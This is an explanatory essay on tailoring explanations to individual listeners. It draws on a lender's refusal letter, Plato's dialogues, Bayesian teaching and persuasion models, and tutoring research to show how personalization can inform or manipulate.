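# Tailoring explanations to individual psychology: when teaching becomes exploitation

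## What tailoring an explanation involves

Tailoring, or personalization, means changing the content, wording or emphasis of a message based on something the sender knows about the recipient. A teacher tailors by picking an example that a pupil already understands. Campaigns and advertisers often tailor through microtargeting, which means sending people different messages based on data about each of them, usually to win votes or sales. Experiments have produced conflicting results on how much the targeting helps. An explanation of a decision differs from most other messages because the decision had actual reasons, and a tailored account can stay close to them or depart from them.

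To tailor an explanation, a person or system needs a listener model, which is a set of assumptions about what the listener knows and values, how they tend to judge, and their current state. AI systems can now build such a model for every user. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) describes a feature that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in June 2026, which lets people connect their financial accounts and save "financial memories". OpenAI's launch announcement showed two replies to the same request about saving money. Both recommended spending less and automating savings, but one framed that advice using the user's location and salary.

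### Three letters to Mara

A lender refuses Mara a loan because she spends 46% of her income on debt payments (1,380 out of 3,000 a month), and the lender's limit is 40%. A faithful explanation gives the real reasons for the decision. Here there is only one, so a short letter giving the two percentages and telling her she can ask for a review would be enough.

Suppose the lender knows that Mara has never seen the phrase "debt-to-income ratio". It can tailor the letter to her knowledge by working through the calculation with her own figures. Her monthly payments of 1,380 divided by her monthly income of 3,000 is 0.46, so 46 of every 100 she earns go to debts. The limit would allow payments of 1,200 a month, so she is 180 over. She would come within the limit if her payments fell by 180 or her income rose to 3,450. All of this is true, and she can check it. If the lender had wrongly counted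 240 a month for a car loan she has already paid off, she could see that her real payments are 1,140, or 38% of her income, and object.

Suppose the lender knows she cares about fairness. It tailors the explanation to her values by stressing that the 40% limit applies to every applicant, including long-standing customers. This may well answer a question she had, but it gives her nothing to check in her own file and doesn't address whether 40% is a sensible limit for someone with a secure job and low rent. If the lender does make exceptions for long-standing customers, the claim is false.

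The lender's records might also show that Mara rarely contests a refusal. So the lender writes that it has completed its assessment and closed her application, states the 46% and the 40% correctly, and puts her right to a review in small print on the third page. This is tailoring to a weakness, a habit that leads her to act against her own interests. No sentence in the letter is false and the reason given is the real one, so the explanation counts as faithful. But the lender has used what it knows about Mara to make her less likely to ask for a review. Many people would call this manipulation, meaning influence that is wrongful because of how it works on a person's judgement, although accounts differ on what makes it wrongful. Disclosure would mean telling Mara that the lender had tailored her letter, and on what information. A lender could easily add that to the letter with the worked figures,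 but it is hard to imagine one adding it to this letter.

In the European Union, a review of this kind can be a legal right. When a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess creditworthiness, Article 18(8) of the consumer credit directive, in the copy on the legal site Lawplayer, lets the consumer obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, give their own view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. A summary from the European Parliament describes this as a right to human intervention. The new rules took effect on 20 November 2026, as the Greek journalist Χαλδούπης (2026) reported in *Ενισχυμένη προστασία καταναλωτών στα δάνεια*. Member states must also make sure consumers learn of the right. A lender that didn't mention it would fail that requirement, though mentioning it only in small print might be enough to comply.

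Tailoring can be sorted by what it responds to in the listener, such as knowledge, values or weaknesses, or by what it changes in the message. Rahman and colleagues sort it the second way. They distinguish style-based personalization, which fits the manner of communication to someone's personality, from context-based personalization, which fits the argument's framing and emphasis to their circumstances and values. Mara's letters differ mainly in framing and emphasis, the kind of tailoring that reliably changed people's choices in Rahman and colleagues' experiment.

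### What the explainer wants

An explainer may want to show how a decision came about, help the listener act well, or win the listener's acceptance. Researchers studying recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products, had to separate these aims to measure them. *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems* (Tintarev and Masthoff, 2012) lists seven aims, including transparency (explaining how the system works), effectiveness (helping users make good decisions) and persuasiveness (convincing users to try or buy). "Customers who bought this item also bought" is transparent because it describes how the software selected the item. "It is a funny comedy" may help someone decide whether to watch a film even if the software didn't use that information to recommend it.

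Tintarev and Masthoff measured effectiveness using a procedure from Bilgic and Mooney. A user rates a film from the explanation alone, watches it, and rates it again. The smaller the gap between the ratings, the more effective the explanation. A persuasive explanation only has to raise the first rating. If it raises that rating from three stars to five, but the viewer gives the film three after watching it, the explanation is persuasive but ineffective. Tintarev and Masthoff expected that choosing film and camera features to suit each user would help. In their studies, this tailoring made explanations less effective, though it may have left users more satisfied.

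Persuasiveness mostly serves the provider. According to the survey *Measuring "Why" in Recommender Systems* (2022), it depends on whether users interact with the recommended item, and the explanation need not honestly reflect the model. *A systematic review and taxonomy of explanations in decision support* (2020) found that transparency was the most common purpose in the studies it covered, followed by effectiveness, and noted that persuasiveness can conflict with effectiveness. The explainer and the listener may also have different goals, as in a case from *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) where the explainer wants to generate trust and the listener wants to understand a decision.

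Two measures distinguish these aims. Persuasive effect is how far a message moves beliefs, attitudes or choices towards the position it argues for, whether or not that position is right. Appropriate reliance is accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. For Mara, appropriate reliance means accepting the refusal if the lender has counted her debts correctly and contesting it if the lender has not. The letter that plays on her passivity makes her more likely to accept the refusal in both cases, so anyone measuring only persuasive effect would count the letter as a success.

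The aims can also blur without bad intent. *From Explainable to Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2025) proposes that generative AI should complement technical explanations by answering "Why does this make sense?" rather than "How did the AI decide?", in language adapted to the user. In the paper's example, a hospital system recommends a lower dose of a patient's medication. A technical explanation lists each input's contribution: age +0.12, recent blood pressure −0.08, kidney tests +0.15. The version for a human reader recommends the reduction because the patient's blood pressure has been good and her kidney function shows some decline. This version is far easier to follow, but it omits age and presents blood pressure and kidney function as both supporting the recommendation, although their contributions have opposite signs. A nurse who read it would have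 a sensible medical argument for the lower dose but a poor idea of how the system reached it.

### Plato on fitting speech to the soul

In Plato's *Phaedrus* (translated by Harold North Fowler in *Plato in Twelve Volumes, Vol. 1*, 1914), Socrates asks what a real art of speaking would require. He says a speaker needs more than a stock of effective speeches, just as a physician needs to know which patients should get a drug, when, and how much. The speaker must classify the kinds of soul and the kinds of speech, learn which speeches persuade which souls and why, and recognize which kind of person he is addressing. He can then use elaborate speeches for complex souls and simple ones for simple souls. Socrates considers writing poorly suited to this because a text has the same wording for every reader, whatever they ask.

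Socrates adds that the speaker must know the truth about the subject. He is arguing against Tisias, a teacher of rhetoric who held that a speaker needs only what the audience finds probable. In Tisias's example, a weak but brave man beats up a strong coward and steals his cloak. Tisias says neither should tell the truth in court. The coward should claim there was more than one attacker, and the weak man should ask how someone his size could have attacked someone so big. Each speech fits what a jury already believes about fights.

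Socrates counters that whoever knows the truth is also best at finding what resembles it. This is a weak defence of honest speaking, since it also makes the expert the best-equipped deceiver. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Rhetoric and Poetry* describes a related claim, that only someone free of error can mislead others, as somewhat implausible. The lender that discourages Mara would rate fairly high by these standards of skill, because it knows her file, what sort of person she is, and which words work on her.

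The *Gorgias* considers the speaker's aim. In W. R. M. Lamb's translation, Socrates calls rhetoric a branch of flattery because it "aims at the pleasant and ignores the best". He says rhetoric is to justice what cookery is to medicine, and that if a cook and a doctor had to compete before a jury of children over who understood food, the doctor would starve. Mara's discouraging letter doesn't quite fit this description of flattery because it isn't pleasant, but the lender, like the cook, is indifferent to what is good for the audience.

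Earlier in Plato's *Gorgias* (1925), Gorgias, the orator whom Socrates is questioning, gives a counterexample. He recalls visiting patients with his brother, a doctor, and persuading some to accept medicine or surgery when his brother could not. This presumably did the patients good. But Gorgias then boasts that an orator could use the same skill to beat a real doctor in a contest for the post of city physician. The patients could not tell from his speech whether he was using that skill to support a real doctor or to compete with one.

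The two dialogues are more consistent than their tone suggests. The *Gorgias* itself mentions a noble kind of rhetoric, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, but names no one who practises it. The *Phaedrus* describes what such rhetoric would require. On that reading, Plato objects to fitting speech to the listener only when the speaker lacks knowledge of the subject or care for the listener's good.

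### Herman's distinction

Bernease Herman (2017) first stated the problem clearly for AI in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*. The paper discusses explanations that approximate a complicated model with something simpler, such as a short decision tree. Mara's lender applies one rule, so there is nothing to approximate. A lender that scored applicants on hundreds of inputs would have to choose what to leave out of its explanation.

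Herman calls an explanation strategy descriptive if it produces the explanation with the highest fidelity that a given format allows. Fidelity is how closely the explanation matches the model. One can measure the mismatch as the average of (f(x) − g(x))², where f(x) is the model's output for a case and g(x) is the output that the explanation predicts. A persuasive strategy gives up some fidelity to better fit the user's preferences, knowledge or other characteristics. "Persuasive" is broader here than in ordinary speech, since it includes simplifying a decision tree so that a person can follow it, and Herman treats both user trust and user understanding as persuasive goals. She asks, "When is it unethical to manipulate an explanation to better persuade users?" but leaves the question open.

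Herman worried that bias could spread through the field without anyone intending it. People tend to trust and understand explanations that match what they already expect. If researchers score explanations by asking users, then past some point they reward agreement with the user's mistakes. Journals publish the top-scoring explanations, and other researchers copy them.

One of the two remedies she proposed is to work in separate steps, first building the most faithful explanation the format allows and then altering it for the user. A researcher might fit a decision tree 40 levels deep and then cut everything below level 10. Because the full tree still exists, anyone can measure how much less faithful the shortened one is.

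The other remedy is to include the relevant facts about the user in the formula that the explanation optimizes. Herman's example is "user conviction", a number C between 0 and 1 for how far a person trusts their own judgement over the explanation. It multiplies the squared gap between what the user expects and what the explanation predicts. Suppose a model puts an applicant's risk of default at 30% and the applicant expects 10%. If one simply adds Herman's term to the fidelity error, the explanation should give the value g that minimizes (30 − g)² + C(10 − g)², which is (30 + 10C)/(1 + C). The applicant hears 30% if C is 0, but if C is 1 they hear 20%, ten points too low, because of what they already believed. The formula allows this distortion, but an auditor can at least see C and set it to zero. Herman admits that any trait missing from the formula will still bias the result, that finding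 out what each user knows is expensive, and that formulas with several competing goals are hard to optimize.

*PONTE* (Vineis, Silvestri and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the remedy of separate steps. It starts with standard tools that compute which inputs drove a prediction and what changes would reverse it. A language model then turns this fixed material into prose, following four settings for the reader: how technical, how long, how deep, and how much practical guidance. Software checks that the numbers in the draft match the originals and that the text mentions every input that would have to change. A language model also scores the draft against the four settings, and drafts that fail any check go back for rewriting. On loan-default data, the numbers were right in 96–99% of drafts even without the checks. The checks mostly improved completeness, which rose from 88% to 98% with one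 language model and from 91% to 98% with the other. Seventeen people, playing loan applicants, bank officers, patients or clinicians, mostly found the results clear and satisfactory, but the study did not test whether the explanations improved anyone's decisions.

In PONTE, the reader's feedback adjusts the settings. A lender could control them instead, and reduce the practical guidance for applicants who rarely complain. The letter that discourages Mara would pass PONTE's check on numbers, because both percentages are correct. Comparing the letter with the reasons for the refusal would not show that the lender had moved the mention of her right to a review to page three, because that right played no part in the refusal.

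## How an explainer chooses what to say to a particular listener

A debt that grows by 2% a month grows by almost 27% a year, because each month's interest is added to the sum that earns interest. A customer who multiplies 2 by 12 will expect 24%. A lender that wants to correct this mistake could show the formula, 1.02¹² = 1.268, or compare the debt to a snowball that picks up more snow as it gets bigger. Both messages are true, and which one works better depends on the reader.

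Cognitive scientists have a formal model of this choice, known as Bayesian Teaching. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, apply it to explanations of AI systems. Its core is one line:

P_T(x|Θ) ∝ P_L(Θ|x)

Θ (theta) is the target belief, the one the explainer wants the listener to end up with, and x is a message the explainer could send. P_L(Θ|x) is the listener model, the probability that this listener would assign to Θ after receiving x. P_T(x|Θ) is the probability that the explainer picks x when the target is Θ. L stands for learner and T for teacher. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so if one message would leave the listener twice as confident in Θ as another, the explainer picks it twice as often. The probability of picking each message is its P_L(Θ|x) divided by the sum of P_L(Θ|x) over all the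 available messages.

Suppose an expert would believe the true figure, 27%, with probability 0.9 after seeing the formula and 0.6 after hearing the snowball analogy. For a novice, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.8. A teacher picks the formula for the expert with probability 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.60, and the analogy for the novice with probability 0.8/(0.5 + 0.8) = 0.62.

Now suppose the lender wants customers to believe the false figure, 24%. If a customer considers only the true figure and 24%, the probability of the false belief is one minus the probability of the true one, so both choices reverse. The lender most likely gives the expert the analogy and the novice the formula, which the novice can't follow.

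| Listener | Belief in 27% after the formula | Belief in 27% after the analogy | Likelier message if the target is 27% | Likelier message if the target is 24% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.9 | 0.6 | Formula (0.60) | Analogy (0.80) |
| Novice | 0.5 | 0.8 | Analogy (0.62) | Formula (0.71) |

The lender can switch between informing and deceiving its customers without learning anything new about them or saying anything false. In this example, being able to tell experts from other customers helps both aims equally, adding 0.15 to the average belief the lender wants to raise. If half the customers are experts and the lender can't tell which, either message leaves an average belief of 0.70 in the truth and 0.30 in the false figure. An honest lender that can tell them apart, and sends each customer the message that informs them better, raises the average belief in the truth to 0.85. A deceptive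 lender that can tell them apart raises the average belief in the false figure to 0.45.

The full equation also multiplies the listener's belief by P(x), a term that makes some messages more likely from the start. Yang and colleagues note that researchers often use it to favour simple explanations, and that it can also represent the effort of producing an explanation. If the lender favours the formula by 0.7 to 0.3 because it is short, the novice now gets the formula with probability 0.59, even though the analogy would teach them more.

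Yang and colleagues warn that an inaccurate model of the listener leads to unreliable and confusing explanations. A lender that mistakes a novice for an expert will usually send the formula and leave the novice at 0.5. A deceiver who makes the same mistake would send the novice the analogy and so teach them the truth.

### Machine teaching

Computer scientists study a similar problem called machine teaching. A teacher who already knows the answer looks for the best training data to give a learner, which may be a person or a program. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a learner that must locate a cut-off between 0 and 1 to within 0.001. With randomly chosen examples, the learner needs about 1,000. If it can choose its own questions, it needs about 10, because each answer halves the remaining range. A teacher needs to give it only two examples,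 one just below the cut-off and one just above.

In machine-teaching theory, teaching a learner and corrupting one are the same optimization problem. An attacker who poisons a program's training data counts as a teacher with a harmful goal.

A teacher who wants a learner to believe something true may do best by saying something false. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a learner estimates the slope of a line but pulls every estimate towards zero. The true slope is 1. If the teacher shows the point (1, 1), which is on the line, the learner estimates a slope of only ½. To get the learner to 1, the teacher has to show the point (1, 2), which isn't on the line. By the same logic, a lender that knows a customer halves the figure in every warning would state double the true figure. The customer would end up with the right belief, but the explanation would not be faithful.

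This only works if the teacher has judged the learner correctly. A learner that discounts more heavily than the teacher assumed arrives at ⅔ from the same point, and one that doesn't discount at all arrives at 2. The mathematics doesn't require the teacher to be honest unless someone adds that constraint. Zhu and colleagues distinguish an honest teacher, who must label every example correctly, from a lying teacher, who may attach any label, and they remark that lying may raise ethical questions in education.

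### How people teach and learn from examples

In *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014) reported three experiments testing whether people choose examples in roughly this way. Their model also assumes that the learner knows a helpful teacher chose the examples and takes that into account when interpreting them, and that the teacher expects this.

In the first experiment, 18 students saw rectangles on a board and marked two points to help someone else guess each one. The computer showed whether each point fell inside or outside the rectangle. After adjustment for area, 87% of the inside points were in the corners, and 97% of the outside points were in the band closest to the rectangle's edge. Random choice would have spread the inside points evenly. Other students then had to guess rectangles from two points. When they believed a teacher had chosen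 two inside points, they tended to draw a rectangle with the points in its corners, but students who had picked the points themselves did not. But when one point was inside and the other outside, only the students who had first acted as teachers placed the inside point as the model predicts.

The second experiment used 27 cards showing lines of different lengths, mostly medium. When 28 people each picked three cards to teach someone the range of lengths, nearly half chose a short, a medium and a long line. Another 84 people saw three cards and judged which other lengths belonged to the set. They accepted a narrower range when told that a teacher had chosen the cards than when told that the cards were a random sample. The narrowest range came from people who read meaning into a random sample because they were told that a teacher had picked it.

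In the third experiment, students had to show how three variables affected one another by choosing which two to switch on. Their choices correlated with the model's predictions at 0.94 to 0.97. When the evidence fitted two causal patterns equally well, learners who thought a teacher had chosen the evidence leaned towards the pattern a teacher would have used it to show.

The teaching results are stronger than the learning results. In the third experiment, students who had taught first showed all four predicted effects on learning, but students who had not taught showed only two. People may need some practice at teaching before they fully work out what a teacher's choices imply. Shafto and colleagues also point out that the concepts they tested are much simpler than those taught in schools.

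An experiment on AI explanations is closer to the lender's situation. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, asked people to predict which of two labels an image classifier would give to a picture. They used an image-recognition program as their model of the listener. With it, they chose example pictures that would lead the program to the classifier's answer, and highlighted the important parts of each picture. People who saw this material correctly predicted the classifier's answer 55.04% of the time, compared with 49.83% for people who got no explanation.

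Most of the gain came from predicting the classifier's errors. Without help, people assumed the classifier would see what they saw, so they predicted only 32.54% of its mistakes. Explanations raised this to 43.98% but reduced the share of its correct answers that people predicted from 85.26% to 78.90%. Two-thirds of the pictures were ones the classifier had got wrong, so predicting errors counted for more than it would with a mostly accurate system. The comparison with no explanation also can't show how much the careful choice of examples contributed. And the same program was used to model every participant, so the study tested modelling people in general, not tailoring explanations to each person.

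In a follow-up, Yang and colleagues used the listener model to find both helpful and misleading examples, and let people choose between sets. People only slightly preferred the helpful sets to random or misleading ones. A listener's sense of which explanation is better would therefore be weak protection against someone who uses such a model to mislead.

### What a trusted teacher leaves out

The learners in Shafto and colleagues' experiments drew conclusions from what the teacher had not shown. An example shows why this is reasonable. Suppose a child thinks there is a 50% chance that a toy has a light, and then sees an adult make the toy squeak. If the adult found the squeak by accident, the child has learned nothing about the light and should stay at 50%. But suppose the adult knows the toy and is teaching the child, who expects such a teacher to show the light 90% of the time if there is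 one. If the teacher shows only the squeak, the probability of a light falls to (0.5 × 0.1)/(0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1), or about 9%.

If there is no light, the child has learned this without having to search for it. But if the teacher is hiding a light, the same reasoning leaves the child 91% sure that there isn't one. A warier child, who expects teachers to show everything only half the time, would still put the chance of a light at 33%. This child is harder to deceive but also learns less from an honest teacher, because less trust makes the teacher's silence weaker evidence.

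In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) ran an experiment of this kind with 85 preschoolers in a science museum. Their toy squeaked, lit up, played music and had a hidden mirror. One group of children saw an adult say "I'm going to show you how my toy works" and make it squeak. A second group saw the same demonstration, but the adult then stopped, saying she had to take care of something. A third group saw an adult who seemed to discover the squeak by accident, and a fourth saw no demonstration. The adult then invited every child to play with the toy and figure out how it worked.

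Children who had received the full lesson found an average of 0.72 of the three other functions, compared with 1.3 after the interrupted lesson, 1.2 after the accident and 1.15 with no demonstration. They also tried fewer kinds of action (4.0, against 5.3 to 6.15 in the other groups) and spent 68% of their playing time on the squeaker, compared with 53% after the interrupted lesson and 38% after the accident. The interrupted group is the most informative comparison because those children heard the same teaching phrases but had no reason to think that the teacher had finished.

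In a second experiment, with 64 children, some children only overheard the lesson. Those who heard an adult teaching another child later found an average of 0.75 other functions, not far from the 0.50 found by children who were taught directly. Those who heard an adult teaching their parent found an average of 1.31. Bonawitz and colleagues' explanation is that a teacher chooses what to show according to what the learner already knows, so a lesson for another child also suits the listening child, but one for a parent may leave out things the child needs. They concede that children may have paid less attention to a lesson given to a parent, though these children learned the squeak equally well.

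If their explanation is right, an omission is more persuasive when the message seems meant for the listener. A customer who reads a general leaflet that doesn't mention a right of review may assume that the leaflet doesn't cover her case. The same omission in a personal letter based on her own figures suggests that she has no such right.

Later work qualifies the finding about exploration. In *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, preschoolers again played with a toy that had four functions. Teaching instructions led them to explore the target function more deeply, but reduced the variety of their actions and discoveries only when an adult had also demonstrated that function. To narrow their search, children apparently needed to see the teacher choose something to show, as well as to be in a lesson.

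Listeners penalize omissions when they can see them. In *Not by number alone* (Bass, Hawthorne-Madell and colleagues), 1,024 adults rated a cartoon teacher who demonstrated some or all of a gadget's functions. They gave lower ratings to a teacher who knew all four functions and showed two than to one who showed the only two he knew. When the teacher held something back, ratings also depended on whether he had shown the useful functions (the time and the weather) or the trivial ones (a beep and a greeting). Unlike the learner in the cartoon, the raters had watched the teacher discover what the gadget did. A customer reading a lender's letter is like the learner, because the customer hasn't seen what the lender knows.

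### A listener who knows what the speaker wants

Children in a museum have good reason to assume that an adult is being helpful. A more guarded listener knows that the speaker wants a particular outcome and takes that into account. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) found that a speaker can still gain a lot from persuading such a listener.

In their example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict, whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts only if the probability of guilt is at least 50%, so without more evidence she always acquits. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including which tests to run and which witnesses to question, but must report the full result. The judge knows how the investigation works and that the prosecutor designed it to get convictions.

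If 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, a perfectly accurate investigation would lead to 30 convictions. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that produces incriminating reports on all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A judge who sees an incriminating report correctly concludes that the chance of guilt is 50%, which is just enough to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing that 70% are innocent.

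The same method works for any threshold t above 0.3. The prosecutor adds innocent defendants to the incriminated group until the guilty make up a share t of it. Since 30% of defendants are guilty, the group makes up 0.3/t of all defendants. A judge who requires 75% certainty convicts in 0.3/0.75 = 40% of cases.

Now suppose half the judges have a threshold of 0.5 and half have a threshold of 0.75. If the prosecutor must use one investigation for all of them, the best choice is the one designed for the strict judges, which persuades both kinds and gives a conviction rate of 0.4. The investigation designed for the lenient judges would persuade only them, giving an overall rate of 0.6 × ½ = 0.3. A prosecutor who knows which judge will hear each case can use a different investigation for each kind and get an overall rate of (0.6 + 0.4)/2 = 0.5.

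The whole increase comes from the lenient judges, whose conviction rate rises from 0.4 to 0.6. All the guilty defendants were already being convicted, so every extra conviction is of an innocent person. A lenient judge decides 90% of cases correctly with the common investigation but only 70% with the tailored one, which is no better than acquitting everyone without looking at any evidence. The common investigation had to satisfy the strict judges, and this also protected the lenient ones. Tailoring removes that protection from the listeners who are easiest to persuade.

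Having to say the same thing to everyone only makes a well-meaning teacher less effective. Zhu and colleagues observe that one set of examples generally can't teach every student in a class perfectly, even if the teacher knows exactly how each one learns.

The prosecutor's power depends on the strong assumption that he commits to an investigation in advance and cannot hide or distort what it finds. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a speaker without this commitment never does better, so 0.3/t is an upper limit. They also suggest that if persuasion systematically harms listeners, those listeners are probably not fully rational. In their model, the judge may gain nothing from the prosecutor's report, but on average it never leaves her worse off than having no report.

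### True statements chosen for each voter

A persuader can also tailor messages to what people already believe. In one model in *Social Media and Democracy (2022)*, voters want to pick the better of two options, A and B, and each has a private hint that is right with probability q. Someone who wants A to win and knows every voter's hint sends nothing to those who already lean towards A, because they need no persuading. Each of the others gets a report designed like the prosecutor's. If B is the better option, a share 1 − q of voters would have chosen A without any reports, and the targeted reports raise that share to 2(1 − q). When hints are 70% reliable, votes for the worse option rise from 30% to 60%.

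*Targeted Advertising in Elections* (Titova, 2025) drops the assumption that the speaker commits in advance. In its model, a challenger knows the policy x he would deliver, which is equally likely to be any point on a line from −1 (far left) to 1 (far right). The current policy is at 0. The challenger may be vague but may not lie, so he can name any range of policies that includes x. Left voters would like a policy at −0.2 and right voters one at 0.4, and he needs both groups to win.

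He can't win with public advertising because no shared belief about the new policy would persuade both left and right voters. Left voters will leave the current policy only if they expect the new one to be to its left on average, and right voters only if they expect it to be to its right.

With private messages, the challenger can tell left voters that his policy, x, lies between −0.4 and 0.2, and right voters that it lies between −0.4 and 0.8. The ranges average −0.1 and 0.2, each just attractive enough to win over its audience. Both statements are true whenever x is between −0.4 and 0.2. That range covers 0.6 of a line 2 units long, so his chance of winning is 30%, up from zero. If x is 0.1, left voters have helped elect someone who moves policy away from them, and if x is −0.3, right voters have done so.

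Checking each advertisement for accuracy would find nothing wrong with this campaign. Titova proposes publishing all the advertisements. Left and right voters would then have the same information, so they could no longer hold the different beliefs the challenger needs. Her result also requires that voters can verify the messages. If the challenger could claim anything, targeting would not win him an election he would lose with public advertising.

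### Truth and checking

The teaching equation does not require Θ to be true. Shafto and colleagues add that condition separately by assuming that the teacher knows the correct answer and wants the learner to reach it. They say that the object of teaching is "some objective truth", whereas communication may have other aims, including simply getting people to agree. Without the assumption about the teacher, the equation describes the lender that wants its customers to believe 24% just as well as the one that wants them to believe 27%.

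The equation also leaves out what the listener can do after receiving the message. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that the judge in their example would gain from even a little more information after an incriminating report, because that report leaves her exactly undecided. Suppose she can order an independent test that is right 80% of the time, and the prosecutor hasn't allowed for it. Of every 100 defendants, 60 have incriminating reports. She now convicts 30 of those 60, of whom 24 are guilty and 6 are innocent, and her share of correct decisions across all 100 cases rises from 70% to 88%. A prosecutor who expected the test would design a different investigation, so the benefit might not last.

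A more persuasive message is not necessarily easier for the listener to check. The snowball analogy gives the novice a better chance of believing the true figure, but it fits 35% as well as 27%. The formula gives the same novice only an even chance of believing the true figure, but anyone with a calculator can check it by raising 1.02 to the twelfth power.

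## Adapting to what a learner knows

The novice who can't follow 1.02¹² can learn to. In the formal model of teaching, the teacher picks the message that best suits what a listener already knows. But a tutor also changes what the listener knows, so the tutor has to keep revising the listener model. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes a good tutor as someone who can diagnose a student's specific error, explain the missed step, and adapt the next problem to the misunderstanding.

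### What a tutor adjusts

Suppose a customer thinks a debt growing by 2% a month grows by 24% a year. She may not realize that each month's interest is added to the debt, or she may know this and have multiplied by 12 because the proper calculation was too hard. A tutor can find out by asking what happens to a debt of 100 that grows by 50% a month for two months. If she answers 200, she is adding 50 twice and doesn't realize that the second month's interest is charged on 150. If she answers 225, she understands compounding and only needs a method for longer periods.

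Say she answers 200. The tutor looks for an example from her life. Her rent went up by 10% two years running, from 500 to 550 and then to 605. She remembers that the second increase was bigger, and when the tutor asks why, she can work out that the second 10% applied to a higher rent. Someone who has never rented would need another example.

In the debt example, the tutor asks the learner what 100 becomes after two months at 2% a month. If she says 104, the tutor gives the smallest hint that might be enough, such as asking which sum the second month's interest applies to. If she is still stuck, the tutor asks her to work out 2% of 102. The tutor shows her that the answer is 104.04 only if that fails too. The tutor gives more specific help after each failure and less after each success.

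Education researchers call such temporary support scaffolding. In *Worked examples, cognitive aptitudes and the self‐explanation mechanism*, Bichler, Stadler and colleagues (2026) define scaffolds as tools that help learners do the parts of a task they can't yet do alone. A common scaffold is the worked example, which shows a problem, the steps and the solution. Beginners who solve problems without one often use weak strategies, which may produce the answer but teach them little about how to solve the next problem.

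The tutor then has to take the support away. *Math anxiety predicts initial acquisition of new math skills* describes an eight-problem lesson that begins with fully worked solutions, gradually leaves more of the work to the student, and ends with three problems the student solves alone. The customer could study the full calculation for 2%, finish a half-completed one for 1.5%, and then do 3% by herself. If she gets 43% rather than 36%, she has learned something she can use on other loans.

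Worked examples seem to help partly by getting learners to explain the material to themselves. Bichler and colleagues analysed the written reasoning of 115 university students who had solved six statistics problems. Half of the students were given worked examples, and they learned more. For those with little prior knowledge or limited working memory, part of the benefit came through writing better explanations. An earlier study using the same procedure had found no such link, so the mechanism is still uncertain.

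### When help gets in the way

Guidance that helps a novice can make an expert do worse. Kalyuga (2007), in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, attributes this to the limits of working memory, which can handle only a few new items at once. A novice has no stored knowledge to organize the material, so the guidance provides that organization. An expert already has that knowledge and has to match the guidance against it, which uses attention without adding anything.

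The table gives some of the effects in Kalyuga's review in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.26 SD would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. A minus sign means learners did better without the extra help.

| Help | Alternative | Effect on novices | Effect on more knowledgeable learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations placed inside a wiring diagram (fault-finding test) | Diagram alone | +1.89 | −0.88 |
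| Worked examples in coordinate geometry | Solving problems | +1.20 | −0.36 |
| Definitions placed above difficult words | Glossary at the end | +1.08 | −0.79 |
| Parts of a topic taught separately before the whole (harder questions) | Whole topic from the start | +0.86 | +0.11 |

The wiring study is especially informative because it followed the same trainees as they learned. At first they did best with the explanations, but after intensive training they did better with the diagram alone and found it easier to process. Most of the other studies compared different people, often in groups of 15 to 40, so their exact effect sizes are unreliable.

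The effect also depends on the task and the test. In a simulation of how gases behave, added pictures helped students with little science knowledge and hindered those with more, but when the material was complex enough, the pictures helped both groups. In another study, knowledgeable readers learned more from a science text with fewer explanations when tested on problem-solving or inference, but the fuller version was better for everyone when they only had to reproduce the text.

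"Expert" here means someone fluent in one narrow kind of task, and Kalyuga remarks that even preschoolers can be experts at folding paper. An accountant may need no help with compound interest but a lot of help with a wiring diagram. Job titles and school years are therefore poor guides to what a listener knows. Skipped steps are a better sign of expertise. A customer who immediately writes down 1.02¹² to calculate compound interest doesn't need the idea explained with an example about her rent.

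### How much tutoring helps

Kurt VanLehn's 2011 review tested whether tutoring works better the more often the tutor and student interact, as researchers had long expected. It sorted computer tutors by how closely they follow a student's work. Answer-based tutors respond only to the final answer, step-based tutors respond to each step, and substep-based tutors also ask about the reasoning behind a step. The average effects compared with no tutoring were 0.31 SD for answer-based tutors, 0.76 for step-based and 0.40 for substep-based, according to slides by VanLehn (2012). The effect for human tutoring was 0.79, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Intelligent Tutoring Systems*.

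Knowing which step went wrong therefore seems to help a lot, and finer questioning adds little or nothing. That fits the idea that diagnosis matters, but the averages come from studies of different students and subjects, and a tutor that responds to each step also gives more feedback overall.

Later reviews give reasons to expect smaller gains in ordinary schools. *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2016) found a median gain of 0.66 SD across 50 evaluations of computer tutors, but the gains depended heavily on whether the test was standardized or developed locally. *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?* (2024) pooled 282 randomized trials of tutoring. Effects in the studies resembling large American programmes that aim to raise standardized test scores were only a third to a half as large as in the full set.

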